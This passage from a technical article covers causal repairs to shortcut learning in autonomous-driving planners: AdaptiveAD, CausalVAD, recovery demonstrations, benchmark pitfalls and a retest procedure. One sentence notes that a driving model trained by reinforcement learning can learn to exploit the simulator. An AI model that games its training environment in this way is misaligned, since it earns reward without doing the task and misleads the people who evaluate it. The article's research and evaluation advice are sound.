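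AdaptiveAD has two branches. One builds its map without ego status, detects lanes and road users, and makes a planning decision from them. The other uses ego status and plans without the detection tasks. A separate module combines the two decisions, starting from a summary of the first branch's map so that the scene can influence how much each decision counts.

On nuScenes, splitting the network increased the average distance from the recorded path from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, but reduced the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15%. Without ego status, the first branch could not correct for the car's own movement between frames, so moving objects became blurred. To counter this, Tang and colleagues trained the first branch's map to imitate the second's, which reduced the distance to 0.58 metres and the collision rate to 0.08%.

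The imitation step may let ego status back into the first branch. Tang and colleagues consider this leak negligible because the imitation concentrates on other road users and the information could reach the planner only indirectly, but they did not measure it. One could measure it by training a small network to recover the car's speed from the first branch's map before and after the imitation step, much as Wen and colleagues did with the previous action.

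With its remaining components, AdaptiveAD reached 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for VAD. It processed 3.0 frames per second, against VAD's 3.4.

### Subtracting what the context predicts

CausalVAD, which Tang and colleagues published in 2026, aims at a wider class of cues. It builds on the formula from the first section that averages over contexts, known as backdoor adjustment, and uses a small learned dictionary in place of a full list of contexts:

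1. A trained VAD model processes the training set once, and the researchers collect its internal features for objects, map elements and the predicted movements of road users.
2. A clustering program reduces these to 10, 3 and 6 typical patterns. The patterns form the context dictionary, which then stays fixed.
3. A new network trains from scratch. It compares its features with the dictionary and estimates the part that the context predicts.
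4. A learned gate sets how much of that part to subtract:

S_clean = S − G ⊙ C_spur,

where S holds the original features, C_spur is the part predicted from context, and each entry of G lies between 0 and 1. A similar step corrects the scores that the network uses to classify objects.

Cars on straight lanes in nuScenes nearly always continue straight, so when a bus cuts in from the next lane, the network's features for the bus may be biased towards predicting that it will go straight too. Subtracting the part of those features that comes from the lane should give the bus's sideways movement more weight in the prediction.

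The method follows the backdoor formula only loosely, and Tang and colleagues call it an approximation. The formula weights each context by its overall frequency, while the network weights the dictionary entries by their similarity to the current features. The training loss is also the same as VAD's, so it does not directly reward the network for discarding a spurious cue that predicts the expert's path. A useful context cue, such as a school sign, might also be just as predictable from the dictionary as a useless one.

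CausalVAD nevertheless did better than VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD on which it builds. Its paths were closer to the recorded ones, and the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%, for an extra 6 milliseconds per frame. Tang and colleagues then tested it under conditions likely to bring out shortcuts:

- VAD-tiny's average distance from the recorded path was 0.75 metres on straight stretches and 1.07 on the much rarer turns, while CausalVAD's was 0.55 and 0.69.
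- Strong noise in the map features raised the distance from 0.74 to 2.35 metres for VAD-tiny and from 0.54 to 0.86 for CausalVAD. The same noise in the features of other road users raised it to 0.98 and 0.63.

The noise test is hard to interpret without also testing whether the planner responds to relevant changes, because a planner whose output depended little on other road users would also be insensitive to noise in their features.

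Both projects also set the speed input to zero on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive:

| Model | NAVSIM, correct speed | NAVSIM, zero speed | Bench2Drive, correct speed | Bench2Drive, zero speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 81.2 | 51.5 | 44.4 | 14.6 |
| AdaptiveAD | 86.4 | 61.4 | 49.5 | 19.9 |
| VAD-tiny | 80.5 | 47.1 | 42.7 | 12.1 |
| CausalVAD | 87.2 | 58.1 | 49.8 | 18.1 |

On NAVSIM, the repaired models lost 25 and 29 points, compared with 30 and 33 for the originals. On Bench2Drive, all four models lost between 29 and 32 points. As in the nuScenes speed test, some loss is legitimate. But the results support the claim that the repaired models drive better much more strongly than the claim that they depend less on speed. The CausalVAD paper also describes VAD-tiny as having no ego-status input, so it is unclear where the altered speed entered that network.

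### Changing the demonstrations

If the cue lies in the scenery, the most direct repair is to record or simulate examples in which it no longer predicts the action. These must include both the cue without the action and the action without the cue. PlanT 2.0, which used cones as its signal to change lanes, would need examples of cones beside a clear lane and of blocked lanes with no cones. Even a small share of such examples can help, as the guard-rail case showed.

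The new examples should vary widely, since a network could memorise three new layouts of roadworks as easily as one. The engineer should keep some types of obstacle out of training and use them in the retest.

Bansal and colleagues created the missing examples of returning to the lane by shifting the car up to half a metre and turning it up to 60 degrees in a recorded path, then drawing a smooth path back. They gave these examples a tenth of the usual weight so that the planner would not learn to swerve. They also penalised planned collisions and departures from the road, and ignored the human's path in a random half of the examples. The final planner recovered from all 20 off-centre starts, while the basic planner recovered from none. In another set of tests, the final planner hit a parked car 10% of the time, compared with about half for the basic planner.

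Training on recovery examples may not help until the engineer has dealt with the motion cue. Cheng and colleagues shifted the car's starting position in training and recalculated all coordinates from the new position. This raised the closed-loop score from 71.9 to 86.0 for the planner with only position and heading, and from 77.3 to 86.5 for the planner with dropout. A planner that received speed and acceleration without dropout barely improved, from 80.7 to 81.8. The planner with past motion scored 65.8 without the shifts and 65.1 with them, although the shifted version also used corrected future paths. They suggest that these last two planners were still continuing their own motion, in which case extra examples of drifting would not address their main fault.

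Huang and colleagues replaced the expert's path with the lane centre as the training label where they could, and measured what each part of their method added. On Bench2Drive's merging and overtaking routes, imitation alone gave a mean success rate of 14.9%. Lane-centre labels raised it to 25.4%, an added task of choosing the right lane raised it to 34.1%, and a penalty for paths that would hit other road users raised it to 54.2%. However, the ride was rougher than VAD's, with a comfort score of 12.4 compared with 46.0. Errors in detecting lanes or road users also become errors in the training signal.

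A more varied expert can show several correct actions in the same place. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trained a teacher by reinforcement learning in simulated versions of recorded scenes, then trained a camera-based planner to copy the teacher's paths. The teacher can pursue different driving goals in the same scene, so a given building or row of trees no longer always appears with the same path. But the teacher has information that the cameras lack, so it could brake for hazards the planner can't see. DriveZero achieved the best results on NAVSIM and HUGSIM without any human paths, but on those benchmarks a model that couldn't see the traffic also came close to one with cameras.

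Reinforcement learning can also train the driving model itself. In a September 2026 talk listed among KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger reported that such training in reconstructed dangerous scenes cut collisions by 45%. This training weakens the last-action cue because the model's own actions determine what it sees, and a model that waits for the brake light to come on before braking will crash. But the model can learn to exploit the simulator, as PilotNet exploited the distortion in its warped images.

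### When another cue takes over

Removing one cue can increase reliance on the next best one. Suppose that the road in the guard-rail example also has a row of trees, which follows the bends with a noise variance of 0.1. The precisions are now 4 for the road, 20 for the rail and 10 for the trees, and the same method gives these results:

| | Weight on road | Weight on rail | Weight on trees | Error where only the trees mislead |
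|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Rail removed from the input | 0.27 | none | 0.67 | 1.04 |

The repaired network would pass any test that moves the rail, but it relies on the trees more than twice as much as before. Its error where the trees are misleading is five times what it was, because using the rail had partly limited their influence.

Cheng and colleagues' planners come closest to a real example. Removing past motion from the inputs greatly improved the driving but left a shortcut through speed, acceleration and steering angle. The researchers did not measure how strongly the planners had relied on those three inputs before the change, so the results don't show whether that reliance grew.

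### Why the old benchmark is a poor judge

If a benchmark rewards the shortcut, a successful repair may lower the score. Choosing models by how closely they match the expert would have rejected two that performed better on the task itself. In the hopping task, the noise-free version of Wen and colleagues' method had about ten times the mean squared error of ordinary training when predicting the expert's actions (0.0095 against 0.0009), but it earned a reward of 683 instead of 293. Huang and colleagues trained one planner without any imitation of the expert's path. Its average distance from that path was 2.89 metres, compared with 0.87 for pure imitation, but its success rate on the merging and overtaking routes was 33.4% instead of 14.9%.

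A higher score is just as ambiguous. AdaptiveAD and CausalVAD both came closer to the recorded paths on nuScenes, but a blind network can do very well on that measure using ego status alone, so better use of that shortcut could produce the same gain.

Distance from the recorded path also does not distinguish between very different errors. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) points out that a harmless change of speed can score worse than leaving the road. For example, a car that plans to drive at 9 m/s where the human drove at 10 m/s will be 4 metres behind after four seconds. A car that keeps the human's speed but drifts 3 metres sideways onto the pavement has the smaller error.

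### A procedure for the retest

Before starting the repair, the engineer should set aside test scenes and train a control, which is the same model trained with the same amount of data and computing but without the repair. Without this control, any improvement might be due to the extra training. Both versions need several training runs with different random seeds.

1. Repeat the test that exposed the cue, and measure the response in metres or metres per second. Include new forms of the cue. If the model used to swerve for orange cones in the next lane, try barrels and cones of another colour as well.
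2. Check that relevant responses survive. Put a real hazard in the road, both with the cue and without it. If the repair concerned speed, check that the car still begins to brake earlier when it is travelling faster.
3. Look for a replacement. Go back to the dataset checks, pick out the cues that predict the action best now that the first one is gone, and change each of them in turn.
4. Run an independent closed-loop test on routes, and preferably in a simulator, that played no part in developing the repair. The test should start before the driver reacts and include road users that the place and starting speed do not predict.

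Bansal and colleagues carried out an early version of the second step. They ran their final planner in 20 scenes with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly every time. However, 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 independent scenes without a failure.

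Shared tests with hidden scenes help with the fourth step, because nobody can tune a repair to scenes they haven't seen. KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab are organising such a challenge in AlpaSim.

The results can then guide the next decision:

| Response to the cue | Response to real hazards | Independent closed-loop result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Kept | Same or better | Accept the repair for this cue |
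| Gone | Kept | Worse | Look for a replacement cue or for useful information that the repair removed |
| Gone | Weaker | Any | Reject the repair, and teach the missing response first |
| Smaller | Kept | Same or better | Accept it as a partial repair, and record how much reliance remains |
| Unchanged | Kept | Better | Keep the better model, but treat the shortcut as unrepaired |
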